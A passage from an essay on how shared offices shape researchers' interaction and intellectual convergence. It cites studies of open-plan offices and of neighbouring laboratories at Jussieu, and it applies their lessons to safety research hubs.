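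Removing walls is not a reliable way to get people talking. Ethan Bernstein and Stephen Turban studied two large companies that switched to open-plan offices and found that employees then spoke face to face much less and sent more electronic messages. This is compatible with the other studies, because people can sit near their colleagues and still need some privacy. Researchers who have to concentrate for long stretches would probably react the same way, which is an argument for private workrooms and a shared dining table.

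The finding that neighbours grow more similar may be the one that applies most strongly to safety hubs. Laboratories at Jussieu came to cite more of the same literature as their neighbours although they had different funders, different fields and no common cause. Members of a hub often share all three, and they start out more alike. Convergence can be useful. Catalini quotes the economist Robert Solow, who said that the location of his office and his friendship with Paul Samuelson drew him from statistics into mainstream economics, where he won a Nobel prize. But a young field without a settled framework has more to lose than economics did if its researchers converge early on the wrong questions.
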